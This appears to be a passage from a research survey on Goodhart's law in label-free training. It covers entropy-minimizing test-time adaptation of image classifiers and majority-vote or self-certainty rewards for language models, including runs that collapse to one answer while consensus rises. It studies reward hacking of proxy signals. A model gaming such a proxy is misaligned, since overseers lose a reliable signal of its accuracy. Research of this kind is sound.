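Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms that call for different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four. A regressional effect arises because the measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for high values of the measure also selects for noise. An extremal effect occurs when the relation between measure and goal holds in the ordinary range but breaks down at extreme values. A causal effect occurs when someone changes the measure directly without affecting the goal, because the measure was not a cause of it. An adversarial effect requires another agent with its own goals, who learns to produce high values of the measure.

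Causal Goodhart is the variant of Goodhart's law that fits best. Before training, agreement and correctness share causes. When a model knows how to solve a problem, its rollouts agree and tend to be right, so agreement is evidence that the answer is correct. The reward adds another cause of agreement, which acts on every question whether or not the model can solve it. After training, high agreement may mean that the model knew the answer or only that it trained for long enough.

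The worked example helps to rule out the alternatives. The signal fails even though the example contains no noise, with consensus starting out exactly equal to accuracy in all four groups, so a regressional effect isn't needed to explain the failure. The signal also fails at ordinary values, which an extremal effect would leave trustworthy. At *t* = 2 the group that began at 0.70 has a consensus of 0.88, well within the range that the untrained model covered, but its plurality answer is still right only 70% of the time. Before training, a consensus of 0.88 would have gone with an accuracy between 85% and 95%. An adversarial effect would require an adversary with goals of its own, and nothing in the equations represents one.

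Extreme values do play a part in the loss of discrimination, because consensus loses all ability to rank questions only when it is so close to 1 that votes are unanimous. But that is a limit of measurement, and calibration fails long before then. Noise also plays a part in real models. When a team uses a small number of rollouts to pick the questions with the highest consensus, some are picked by luck, with or without training.

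Recalibration on labeled questions can work for a while, but only if those questions went through the same training, because the map from consensus to accuracy changes with every update. In the 0.70 group, accuracy is 70% both at *t* = 2, when consensus is 0.88, and at *t* = 4, when it is 0.98, so a correction fitted before training would be wrong at both times. Once votes are unanimous, recalibration can still make average confidence match average accuracy, but it cannot restore the ranking of questions. Setting a fixed target before training stops the model's current votes from changing what is rewarded, but if that target is the initial plurality answer, training still ends in 100% consensus on it.

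## Experiments with image classifiers adapted by entropy minimization

In the tabular model, a certainty reward raises confidence whether or not the leading answer is right. Between 2020 and 2024, several groups ran similar experiments on image classifiers. They took a classifier built for ordinary photographs, gave it blurred, noisy or otherwise unfamiliar images without their labels, and adjusted it to make more confident predictions, a practice called test-time adaptation. The images came from benchmarks with known labels, so the researchers could then compare the classifier's real accuracy with the accuracy its confidence implied.

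### How Tent changes a classifier

Tent, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2020, adjusts less than 1% of a network's parameters. They sit in the normalization layers, which keep the values inside the network on a common scale. For each channel (one of the many features that a layer computes), a normalization layer subtracts a mean *μ* and divides by a standard deviation *σ*, then applies a learned scale *γ* and shift *β*:

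$$\bar{x}=\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma},\qquad x'=\gamma\,\bar{x}+\beta$$

A classifier normally uses the means and standard deviations of its training images. Tent replaces them with those of the current batch of test images, then moves *γ* and *β* one step in the direction that lowers the entropy of the predictions. Everything else stays fixed. The classifier predicts the labels of each batch before the update, so the update affects only later batches.

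Researchers often replace the means and standard deviations without minimizing entropy, as a baseline called test-time normalization. The difference between Tent and this baseline is the effect of entropy minimization. On ImageNet-C, a benchmark of photographs with 15 types of corruption at five severities, the error rate was 49.9% with normalization alone and 44.0% with Tent.

Wang and colleagues optimized over whole batches with shared parameters to make collapse harder, but a classifier that gives every image the same class with full confidence still has zero entropy. Adaptation can also fail, as when they adapted a classifier of handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers and its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%.

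"Tent: Fully Test-Time Adaptation by Entropy Minimization" compared the change in entropy with the change in classification loss for each of the 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-100-C (small images in 100 classes). Both usually fell, but the rank correlation between the two changes was only 0.22. This suggests that the size of a drop in entropy is only a rough guide to how much the classifier has improved.

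### Calibration after a single step

Even brief entropy minimization can damage calibration while raising accuracy. In *C-TPT*, Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024) studied CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with one caption per class, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the best match. Test-time prompt tuning turns the words before the class name into adjustable vectors and changes them for each unlabeled image to lower the entropy of the prediction. The experiments used one optimization step per image.

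The table gives averages over 11 datasets for two versions of CLIP. The last column adds a correction that Yoon and colleagues propose.

| | Original prompt | After entropy minimization | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ViT-B/16 version | 63.7% | 65.0% | 64.8% |
| ECE, ViT-B/16 version | 4.43 | 11.6 | 5.13 |
| Accuracy, RN50 version | 55.9% | 57.7% | 57.8% |
| ECE, RN50 version | 5.61 | 11.7 | 6.20 |

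Accuracy rose by less than two points, and the ECE more than doubled. However, the ECE fell on one of the 11 datasets for the ViT-B/16 version and on at least two (pets and cars) for the RN50 version. Raising confidence improves the calibration of a classifier that starts out underconfident, which may explain these exceptions.

Yoon and colleagues based the correction on a comparison of 80 handwritten prompts. Some had similar accuracy but very different calibration, and the better-calibrated prompts placed the captions of different classes farther apart in the model's internal representation. They therefore added a term that rewards this spread. It removed most of the damage to calibration, although the average ECE stayed slightly above its starting value in both versions.

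They also tried temperature scaling, which divides the scores by a single number, fitted here on labeled ImageNet images. This never changes the top class, but it also reduced the calibration error, so part of the damage was overconfidence. The correction worked better on average than temperature scaling and needed no labels. These figures don't show whether the tuned confidence still ranks right predictions above wrong ones.

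### Why accuracy rises and then falls

Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024) tested whether entropy minimization depends on confident predictions being right in *The Entropy Enigma*. They used ImageNet images with moderate noise and removed every image that the classifier initially got right. These made up 45% of the images, and the classifier was more confident about them, with an average entropy of 1.85 against 2.84 for the whole set. Adapting on the remaining images raised accuracy on held-out images by 10.5%, compared with 12.4% when they kept all the images. The gain was still 7.9% when they removed every image whose true label was among the classifier's top ten guesses.

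Adaptation improved accuracy even when the model's predictions on the images used for it were all wrong, so that confidence couldn't separate right predictions from wrong ones. A gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that confidence tracked correctness on those images.

Press and colleagues explain the gain through embeddings, the lists of numbers a network computes for each image before its final layer. Entropy minimization pulls the embeddings of test images into tighter, more separate clusters. At first these clusters stay near the embeddings of training images from the same classes, and accuracy rises. After many more steps the clusters drift away from the training embeddings, and accuracy falls.

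One study ran Tent on a ResNet-50 classifier for 50,000 iterations on many corrupted datasets. Accuracy first rose and then fell, but the quality of the test images' clusters improved in more than 98% of cases during both periods, so cluster quality alone doesn't distinguish them. The distance between the clusters and the training images does. It barely changed during the rise and grew during the fall, when its correlation with accuracy was −0.79. However, measuring this distance requires the training images, which may not be available. The turning point also varied between datasets, so no fixed number of steps is safe for all of them.

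### An estimate from changed predictions

Press and colleagues turned the clustering result into an accuracy estimate called weighted flips. They classify 1,000 images with the original model and then adapt it for 1,000 iterations, using a method that resets the model at that point to avoid collapse. Next they count the images whose predicted class has changed, giving more weight to those that the original model classified confidently. A curve that they fitted on labeled data converts the weighted count *x* into an accuracy in percent:

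$$f(x)=0.00036\,x^{2}-0.32\,x+75.66$$

The estimated accuracy is about 76% when no predictions change, 47% when the weighted count of changed predictions is 100, and 26% when it is 200. The reasoning is that a classifier with high accuracy on a dataset has already separated it into good clusters, so adaptation changes little.

Over 23 datasets, the estimate missed the true accuracy by an average of 5.75 points, compared with 8.17 for the best competing method and 26.02 for average confidence. The method did worst on ImageNet-A, a set of deliberately difficult photographs, where it missed by 21.6 points. It also missed by 16.6 points on the ten-class CIFAR-10, because adaptation changed at most about five predictions per dataset, so there were almost no changes to count.

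Press and colleagues reason that the number of changed predictions reflects the accuracy of the original classifier, and that adaptation only serves to reveal it. The estimate is good, but anyone who plans to deploy the adapted model needs that model's accuracy instead. The result is still useful here because the number of changed predictions compares the model with a fixed starting point. Entropy minimization doesn't directly reward that number, as it does final confidence.

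### Estimating the accuracy of the adapted classifier

In *AETTA*, Lee, Chottananurak and colleagues (2024) estimated the accuracy of the adapted classifier itself. They adapted a ResNet-18 with six methods, including Tent. For each batch of 64 images, they estimated the accuracy without labels, compared the estimate with the true accuracy, and only then updated the classifier on that batch. They adapted the classifier to each of 15 corruptions separately in one setting, and to all 15 in a row in the other.

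The table shows the average error of three estimates, in percentage points, for classifiers adapted with Tent.

| Estimate | CIFAR-10-C, separate | CIFAR-10-C, in a row | CIFAR-100-C, separate | CIFAR-100-C, in a row | ImageNet-C, separate | ImageNet-C, in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 6.3 | 41.1 | 17.3 | 58.3 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Agreement with the previous checkpoint | 18.7 | 46.3 | 40.1 | 80.9 | 70.6 | 68.3 |
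| AETTA | 4.0 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 6.1 | 5.7 |

The confidence figures include temperature scaling, a standard correction for overconfidence, which did not make them reliable. On CIFAR-100-C the long sequence made Tent fail. Its accuracy fell, its confidence rose, and its predictions concentrated on a few classes, so the error of average confidence more than tripled. SAR, which filters out unreliable images and updates more cautiously, did not fail in this way on CIFAR-10-C, where the error of average confidence was 5.2 points in both settings. The size of the error therefore depends heavily on whether adaptation collapses. On ImageNet-C the error was about 20 points in either setting.

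Agreement with the previous checkpoint was an even worse estimate of accuracy. Lee and colleagues compared the classifier with its own state one update earlier, because the usual version of this estimate requires several separately trained models. Two states one update apart make almost the same predictions, whatever their accuracy. The estimate's average error was 81 points, so on average the two states must have agreed on more than 80% of the images while the classifier was right on fewer than 20%.

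AETTA also uses agreement, but between the adapted classifier and ten runs of it with dropout. The average share of images on which they disagree equals the error rate under two conditions. The runs must behave like independently trained classifiers, and the predictions must be calibrated. Collapse violates the calibration condition, because a classifier that is certain of a wrong class will often give the same class with parts of the network switched off. Lee and colleagues therefore multiply the disagreement *D* by a correction:

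$$\text{estimated error}=\left(\frac{E^{\text{avg}}}{E^{\max}}\right)^{-3}D$$

Here *E*^avg is the entropy of the average prediction over the batch, and *E*^max is the highest value it can take. If the classifier spreads its predictions evenly over the classes, the ratio *E*^avg/*E*^max is 1 and the correction leaves the disagreement unchanged. If the ratio falls to one half, the correction multiplies the disagreement by eight, so a disagreement of 10% becomes an estimated error of 80%.

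Tent minimizes the entropy of each image's prediction, not the entropy of the batch's average prediction. A healthy classifier can lower the first while still assigning different images to different classes. Low entropy of the average prediction is a symptom of collapse that Tent's loss doesn't directly target, which is probably why it is still informative. However, a batch in which most images really do belong to one class would also look like a collapse.

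AETTA's errors of about six points are close to the best one could expect, because in a batch of 64 images with a true accuracy of 50%, chance alone moves the observed accuracy by about five points on average. AETTA failed in some cases, though. With another adaptation method, EATA, it missed by 20 points on CIFAR-100-C when the corruptions came separately. An older estimate, which compares the adapted classifier with the original on deliberately perturbed images, missed by only 8 points.

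Lee and colleagues also used the estimates to decide when to reset a failing classifier to its original state. One existing rule resets the classifier when the running average of the entropy loss drops below a threshold, so it relies on the same quantity that adaptation minimizes. The next table shows the change in accuracy, in points, from each rule.

| Adaptation method | Reset by entropy threshold | Reset by AETTA |
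|---|---|---|
| Tent | +24.1 | +36.8 |
| EATA | 0.0 | +48.6 |
| SAR | 0.0 | −5.7 |
| CoTTA | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| RoTTA | −2.0 | −6.0 |
| SoTTA | 0.0 | −5.0 |

The entropy rule helped Tent recover but did not detect EATA's failure at all. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the rule's fixed threshold, and a better threshold might have caught more. AETTA helped both methods recover, but it also reset some classifiers that were working well. It raised accuracy by 11.7 points on average over the six methods, compared with 8.7 points for resetting at every change of corruption, which requires knowing when the changes happen.

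### Agreement between separately adapted models

The most encouraging result for accuracy estimation comes from Kim, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line*. It concerns a pattern that earlier work had found in large collections of classifiers. Plot each classifier's accuracy on familiar images against its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and on many datasets the points fall along a straight line. The same happens for the agreement between pairs of classifiers, and the two lines nearly coincide. Writing Φ⁻¹ for the inverse of the normal distribution function, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, the pattern is

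$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{new}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{old}})+b,\qquad \Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\text{new}})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{agr}_{\text{old}})+b$$

with the same *a* and *b* in both equations. Agreement needs no labels, so a team can find *a* and *b* from the second equation and use them in the first. If *a* were 0.75 and *b* were 0, a classifier with 95% accuracy on familiar images would get an estimate of 89% on the new ones. The method, called ALine, fails when the points don't lie on a line. On CIFAR-10 images with added noise, for instance, classifiers with 92% to 95% accuracy on clean images ranged from 10% to 50% on the noisy ones.

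Kim and colleagues found that test-time adaptation restores the linear relationship. On those noisy images, adapting with Tent raised the share of variance explained by a straight line from less than 0.4 to nearly 1, for both accuracy and agreement. The pattern held across most of their nine kinds of shift and seven adaptation methods, whether or not adaptation raised accuracy.

They then compared accuracy estimates on the adapted models. Their results on ImageNet-C separate the effect of entropy minimization from that of normalization:

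| Adaptation on ImageNet-C | Accuracy | Error of average confidence | Error of ALine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 17.3 | 6.0 |
| Normalization only | 31.0% | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Tent | 43.4% | 12.7 | 4.6 |
| ETA | 43.4% | 34.4 | 3.7 |

With normalization alone, average confidence was a very good estimate of accuracy, better than ALine, but entropy minimization made it a poor one. ETA is a version of entropy minimization that skips images with uncertain or redundant predictions. It reached the same accuracy as Tent, but the error of the confidence estimate was almost three times as large with ETA as with Tent. ALine became slightly more accurate with both methods.

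Tent did less damage to confidence as an estimate of accuracy on other datasets. On CIFAR-10-C, the error of average confidence was 7.5 points with normalization alone and 7.7 with Tent. On CIFAR-100-C, it rose from 11.8 to 14.9. One reason is that average confidence can exceed accuracy by at most the error rate, which for Tent was 15% on CIFAR-10-C and 57% on ImageNet-C. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, Tent cut the error of average confidence from 21.7 points without adaptation to 6.9.

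A theorem may explain why adaptation straightens the line. For linear classifiers and normally distributed data, it guarantees a line for accuracy if the shift only rescales the class averages and their spread without changing direction. Kim and colleagues checked whether the embeddings of familiar and noisy images met this condition. The cosine similarity between their class averages, where 1 means the same direction, was 0.69 before adaptation and 0.99 after Tent. But normalization alone also gave 0.99, so replacing the means and standard deviations seems to account for most of the change. Entropy minimization mainly leaves the line intact. The theorem covers only accuracy, and the matching line for agreement remains an empirical finding.

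### Why agreement can outlast confidence

Tent's loss depends only on the classifier's own probabilities. When adaptation raises confidence without changing any prediction, as in the tabular model, agreement with another classifier stays the same because it depends only on each classifier's top class.

Adaptation does change some predictions, but the loss doesn't reward one classifier for matching another. Classifiers with different architectures and starting points also make partly different mistakes, so when one becomes certain of a wrong answer, another may still disagree. A checkpoint one update older has almost the same weights and therefore makes almost the same mistakes, which is why it was useless in Lee and colleagues' experiments.

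ALine is further protected because it assumes only that agreement and accuracy change in the same way between familiar and unfamiliar images, not that they are equal. When Kim and colleagues used plain agreement as the estimate on ImageNet-C, its error was 3.9 points with normalization, 7.5 with Tent and 8.0 with ETA. So agreement also drifted from accuracy, though much less than confidence did, and the comparison with familiar images corrected for the drift.

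These protections have limits. Two classifiers that have collapsed onto the same class agree perfectly, and classifiers trained on the same data share some errors. ALine also needs several models and a labeled set of familiar images, although 5% of the original set was nearly enough. Consensus within one language model lacks the main advantage of this approach, since all the rollouts come from one set of weights and a majority-vote reward directly trains them to agree. Using several language models would be closer to Kim and colleagues' design, although Ding's results suggest that different models can also share wrong answers.

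### Choosing a model by its entropy

Tent has settings such as the learning rate and the batch size, and a team without labels must choose them somehow. One option is to pick the candidate with the lowest entropy. Kim and colleagues compared this rule with picking the candidate that is most accurate on familiar, labeled images. The figures are the gap in accuracy, in points, between the chosen model and the best available one:

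| Candidates differ in | Dataset | Lowest entropy | Best on familiar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | ImageNet-C | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Learning rate | ImageNet-C | 20.5 | 9.7 |
| Batch size | ImageNet-C | 42.3 | 5.6 |
| Architecture | Camelyon17 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Learning rate | Camelyon17 | 48.4 | 1.1 |
| Number of adaptation steps | Camelyon17 | 33.1 | 0.0 |

Entropy worked well for choosing between architectures and very badly for choosing a learning rate. A likely reason is that the learning rate and the number of steps control how strongly adaptation lowers entropy, so the candidate with the lowest entropy has often been adapted too far. Zuo and colleagues' suggestion to choose language-model checkpoints by entropy or majority ratio carries the same risk.

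Entropy worked well on CIFAR-10-C, where it picked the best number of adaptation steps, while choosing by familiar images was 0.2 points off. A rule that combines low entropy with varied predictions across images avoided most of the large errors on ImageNet-C, where it was within 1.5 points of the best model for every setting. But on Camelyon17, the same rule chose a learning rate that lowered accuracy by 46 points.

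## Training curves of language models rewarded for consensus or certainty

Entropy minimization made image classifiers more confident than they were accurate, by amounts that varied widely between runs. Reinforcement learning on language models gives a fuller record of how such a gap opens. The training software logs the reward at every step, so when the reward is based on a majority vote or certainty, the log tracks the consensus or certainty being used as a sign of accuracy. Researchers who have the correct answers but don't use them in the reward can then plot accuracy beside it.

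### What a reward curve measures

Under a majority-vote reward, the average reward across a question's rollouts equals the consensus on that question. Some papers average this value over many questions and plot it as "pseudo-reward".

The most frequent answer to a question is at least as common as the correct answer, so average consensus is never lower than the accuracy of single rollouts on the same questions. Once consensus reaches 100%, it overestimates that accuracy by the error rate.

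A curve of averages reveals much less about discrimination. Suppose a model's most frequent answer is right on seven of ten questions, and average consensus is 0.90. The 0.90 could come from any of these patterns:

| Consensus on the seven right answers | Consensus on the three wrong answers | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

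All three patterns produce the same point on the curve, so the curve determines the AUROC only when average consensus reaches 1, where the AUROC is 0.5. The runs below are therefore mostly evidence about set-level estimates.

Many researchers also measure reward on the training questions and accuracy on a separate test, so part of the gap between the two curves may arise because the test is harder. The two curves are directly comparable only in test-time training, where the model trains on the same questions used to measure its accuracy. The models in these runs have between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the questions are mathematical.

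### One answer for every question

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward on three sets of problems. Each step used 16 problems, with 32 rollouts per problem. They measured accuracy on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME and from the AMC, an easier competition in the same series. None of these problems were in the training data.

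The largest training set, DAPO, has 17,398 problems, mostly from a competition mathematics website. At first, accuracy on the held-out tests rose about as fast as in a comparison run that used the correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps, when the model had seen fewer than 10,000 problems, then fell sharply at almost the same time as the average reward jumped. By step 1,200 the model answered 1 to every problem, surrounded by a few incoherent tokens. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (there are eight), it wrote "espionage", a dash and the answer 1.

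Giving the same answer to every problem earns the full reward, so the surprise is how training reaches this behavior. It may do so through the votes on hard questions. Suppose the model has learned to answer "1" in 6 of its 32 rollouts, whatever the question. The training algorithm gives each rollout its reward minus the average reward of the other 31.

- On a hard question, the other 26 rollouts scatter, and no answer appears more than four times. The answer "1" wins the vote, and each of its six rollouts gets 1 − 5/31, or +0.84.
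- On an easy question, 22 rollouts give the right answer. They win the vote, and each rollout that answered "1" gets −22/31, or −0.71.

The hard question therefore strengthens the habit about as much as the easy question weakens it, so which effect is larger overall depends on the mix of questions. Every hard question also reinforces a habit that works on all of them, whereas a correct solution to one problem may help on few others.

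Results on other data fit this account. The same model also collapsed on the easier MATH problems, but only after more than 1,500 steps, or over two passes through 12,000 problems. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, collapsed on DAPO but not on MATH, and had mixed results on AIME problems from 1983 to 2023.

In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) saw a different form of the same failure. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 1,024 science problems, using 16 rollouts for each vote and 8 of them for training. They kept only problems that the untrained model solved in some but not all of 16 attempts, so the correct answers were within its reach. Accuracy rose for a while, then collapsed after about 500 steps.

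They print two responses from step 846. One problem asks for the mass of sucrose that gives a certain concentration in 100 grams of water. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave 0 as its final answer. The other asks for the maximum speed of a wheel driven by a constant torque against friction. The model derived the right formula and again answered 0. Every rollout agreed on 0, so each earned the full reward of 1. (The appendix gives 496 updates as the length of each run, so either this run lasted longer or the two step counts use different units.)

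This model could still solve both problems, whereas the one trained on DAPO had stopped writing coherent text. A model with a low accuracy score can therefore retain a good deal of ability, and the consensus of 100% is wrong in both cases. Both failures are easy to detect without labels. Consensus compares rollouts on the same question, so it cannot show that the model gives every question the same answer, but counting final answers across many questions would. In the DAPO run, the divergence between the trained model and its starting point also jumped when accuracy fell. The reward included a penalty for this divergence, but its coefficient of 0.001 was too small to prevent the collapse.

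### Unanimous votes for wrong answers

A model can also reach near-total agreement when almost none of its initial answers are correct. Wang and colleagues tracked Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct as it trained on the 30 questions of the 2025 AIME. Before training, 0.8% of its rollouts were correct, or about 8 of 960. During training, consensus rose steadily to almost 1, while the accuracy of the voted answers stayed close to zero and the accuracy of single rollouts fell to zero.

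Here consensus overestimated accuracy by nearly 100 points, about the largest error possible. The model had almost no accuracy before training, so this curve is better evidence about consensus as a signal than about harm from training. The paper doesn't say which method produced the curve, but all four that Wang and colleagues tried on this model and test collapsed.

Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME is a more typical case. *From the Inside Out* (Yang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) compared a majority-vote reward with a reward based on the correct answers. Consensus rose in both runs, but much faster under the majority-vote reward, where it soon reached its upper limit and accuracy leveled off around step 125.

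A team without labels would see an upward curve in either run and would have no second run to compare it with. Only the final accuracy shows the difference between the runs, and the next table gives it for three tests. The last column shows how much consensus would overestimate accuracy if consensus ended at 100%.

| Test | Before training | After majority-vote training | After training on correct answers | Overestimate at 100% consensus, majority-vote model |
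|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 7.5% | 22.1% | 62.7% | 78 points |
| AMC | 33.1% | 52.3% | 82.6% | 48 points |
| MATH-500 | 59.1% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 20 points |

Majority-vote training tripled accuracy on the AIME and raised it by about 20 points on the other two tests. But the same level of consensus would correspond to 22% accuracy on one test and 80% on another. The results for training on correct answers are less impressive than they look, because the model trained on the test questions and could have memorized some answers.

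Yang, Xia and colleagues disagree with Zuo and colleagues about what this means. Zuo and colleagues count the zeros that other wrong answers receive after a wrong vote as useful supervision. Yang, Xia and colleagues argue that rewarding consistency regardless of correctness is a major reason why training converges so quickly and gains so little. Both claims can be true at different times, because wrong answers stop receiving these zeros once all rollouts agree. The reward then provides no further signal, so one would expect accuracy to level off soon after consensus reaches its limit.

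In one version, giving less weight to questions where the rollouts produced very few distinct answers and changing how the vote uses confidence together raised average accuracy on the three tests from 51.6% to 53.3%, with no gain on the AIME. Slowing the growth of consensus may make the signal less misleading, but here it improved accuracy only slightly.

The same work shows that a signal can drift even when it is not the reward. During test-time training of Qwen3-8B on the AMC, Yang, Xia and colleagues recorded the model's confidence in the last part of each response, which contains the answer. The whole distribution of confidence values rose, quickly at first and then more slowly, until it stopped at about step 100. A confidence threshold chosen before training would therefore let more answers through afterwards, whether or not more of them were right. To make steps comparable, Yang, Xia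 and colleagues shift the older values so that their center matches that of the current values. The shift uses no labels, so it cannot restore the link between confidence and the chance of being right.

### Successful runs and what consensus did in them

Majority-vote training can produce nearly the same accuracy as training on correct answers. In *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on MATH and tested them on 12 benchmarks in mathematics and science. The table shows average accuracy.

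| Model | Before training | Majority-vote reward | Correct answers as reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.7% | 27.1% | 27.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.0% | 35.6% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.2% | 43.7% | 43.8% |

Models rewarded for matching the majority vote scored at most about half a point below those rewarded for matching the answer key. But Lu and colleagues chose each run's checkpoint by its accuracy on labeled validation questions, so these figures would not show a later collapse. They also don't report consensus at those checkpoints, so the results show that the reward worked, but not whether it remained a good estimate of accuracy.

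Part of the gain probably has little to do with which answers win the vote. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved 50% of the MATH-500 problems but only 33% of the grade-school problems in GSM8K, which are much easier. After majority-vote training, it solved 78% of the GSM8K problems. A model that does worse on easier questions is probably failing at something other than mathematics, such as finishing its response or stating the answer in the expected form. Majority-vote training can correct these failures even when the vote picks a wrong answer.

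Rahman and colleagues tested how much training depends on correct targets. For some share of 2,048 training problems, they replaced the correct answer with the model's most frequent wrong answer, which they found by sampling 96 responses. With up to 30% of the targets wrong, most models learned about as well as with correct ones. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Llama models got worse once half of the targets were wrong, and so did Qwen models on graph puzzles, which resemble little in their training data.

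In most runs of this experiment, a larger share of wrong targets led to a lower training reward, so the reward partly indicated how good the targets were. When Llama trained on mathematics, however, the reward curves were nearly identical whatever the share of wrong targets. It learned to match wrong answers as easily as right ones, so its reward did not indicate their quality. The experiment is an imperfect stand-in for a majority vote because its targets stayed fixed during training, unlike the result of a vote, and because a vote goes wrong mainly on questions where a wrong answer was already ahead. It still explains how accuracy can improve when many votes are wrong.

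Some runs with a majority-vote reward avoided collapse. Shafayat and colleagues trained on the easiest third of DAPO. They selected it by the untrained model's accuracy in one version and by its consensus, which needs no labels, in another. Three passes over this subset take about 1,090 steps, roughly twice as many as training on the full set took to reach peak accuracy. Accuracy on the held-out tests did not fall, and it ended close to the level reached by training with correct answers on all of DAPO. Qwen3-14B-Base did not collapse on these subsets either.

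On the subset selected by accuracy, average reward rose quickly and then settled at about 0.9. Consensus can't be lower than single-rollout accuracy, so the model was right on at most about 90% of its attempts at the training problems. Its accuracy may have been close to that limit, because the untrained model already did well on these problems. The reported accuracy figures can't confirm this, because they come from the harder held-out tests. The estimate is more doubtful for a subset selected by consensus, because that selection also favors questions to which the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

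The easy questions also weakened the training signal. Nine in ten rollouts already matched the vote, so few advantages differed much from zero. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that this left the model too little signal to learn to exploit the reward. They expect that collapse could still occur with longer training.

Among the successful runs, test-time training on the 30 questions of the 2024 AIME is the most instructive for estimating accuracy. Accuracy rose quickly and then stayed level, while the reward came close to its maximum and the model's samples agreed on a single answer to nearly every question. The trained model's majority vote was only modestly more accurate than the untrained model's, as the tabular model predicts when training mostly raises the accuracy of single rollouts to that of the vote.

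A team watching only for a sudden fall in accuracy or for incoherent text would have found nothing wrong with this run. But consensus had become useless for ranking the questions, because it was nearly the same for all of them. It would have been a good estimate of overall accuracy only if the model had solved almost all 30. On the same questions, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B in the earlier table reached 22% after similar training. Consensus can therefore overestimate accuracy almost as much after a stable run as after a collapsed one.

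Shafayat and colleagues attribute the stability to the small number of questions. Updates stop once the model is unanimous on all 30, whereas a large training set keeps supplying new questions on which rollouts disagree. The number of questions can't be the whole explanation, and the accuracy of the starting model seems to matter at least as much. Training on the 2025 AIME, which also has 30 questions, ended with an accuracy of zero. By step 500, Qwen2.5-3B had seen each of its 1,024 science problems about 30 times if the reported batch size of 64 problems applied, yet it still collapsed.

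Rahman and colleagues provide the clearest evidence on how the starting model affects the results. Under a majority-vote reward, only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on an additional trillion tokens of mathematical text, improved and remained stable. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got worse at mathematics while its reward went up. The base version of the same Llama model improved modestly under majority-vote training if it was first trained on 43,500 worked solutions with the reasoning written out. The gains were larger when it had been trained on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text before the worked solutions. Training it on only the final solutions to the same problems did not help, even with the extra mathematical text.

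When the model's preparation included worked reasoning, its reward also took longer to level off. Across their experiments, accuracy improved when the reward climbed slowly but improved little or not at all when the reward reached its maximum almost at once. Yang, Xia and colleagues saw a similar pattern, with consensus rising faster when the model was trained on majority votes than when it was trained on the correct answers. The speed of the rise might therefore be more informative than the level it reaches. However, neither group offers a threshold for what counts as too fast, and the DAPO run's curve rose gradually for hundreds of steps before it jumped.

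### Self-certainty during training

Certainty rewards fail more consistently than majority-vote rewards in these runs. When Rahman and colleagues used self-certainty as the only reward, performance collapsed in every setting where they had tested the majority vote. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B collapsed after roughly 200 steps under self-certainty but did not collapse under the majority vote.

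Lu and colleagues logged self-certainty and accuracy during training with Intuitor, Zhao and colleagues' method. Between steps 30 and 80, Qwen3-1.7B's average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while its accuracy on MATH validation problems fell from 73.43% to zero. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct also ended at zero accuracy while its self-certainty increased.

Unlike consensus, self-certainty has no maximum and no natural relation to a percentage. A value of 55 is an accuracy estimate only if someone has used labeled questions to measure the corresponding accuracy. For Qwen3-1.7B at step 30, a self-certainty of 55 corresponded to 73% accuracy. Anyone who extended that relation to higher values would have expected higher accuracy at step 80.

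Self-certainty can grow without any change in what the model writes, because it gives heavy weight to tokens the model would almost never choose. A rise of 6.51 means that the typical token became about *e*^6.51, or 670, times less likely, although its probability was already below 1 in 10²³ at the start. The text did change in these runs, since accuracy fell, but the size of the increase doesn't indicate how much.

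Repetition can also raise a response's average self-certainty, because repeated text is easy to predict. Lu and colleagues describe a problem about the divisors of 284 in which the late model listed and checked the divisors over and over but left out 142, although it had already calculated that 284/2 = 142. Its average self-certainty on this problem was 101.60, compared with 93.74 at the most accurate checkpoint. Across the responses they examined, the most frequent word's share of the text grew from 9.1% to 11.5% between the best and the last checkpoint.

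They also tried several ways of weakening the reward on Qwen3-1.7B, which help to show how robust the decline is.

| Reward | Peak validation accuracy | Final validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Average self-certainty | 73.4% | 0% |
| Same, with 10% of responses discarded at random | about 73% | 0% |
| Same, with 20% discarded | about 73% | 3.1% |
| Same, with 40% discarded | about 73% | 15.1% |
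| 1 for the two most self-certain responses in each group, 0 for the rest | 75.9% | 6.1% |

The peaks are nearly the same, and the final results are all poor. Replacing the exact score with a ranking helped only briefly, which suggests that the problem is the preference for high-certainty responses, not the size of the scores. Discarding responses at random seems mainly to have delayed the fall.

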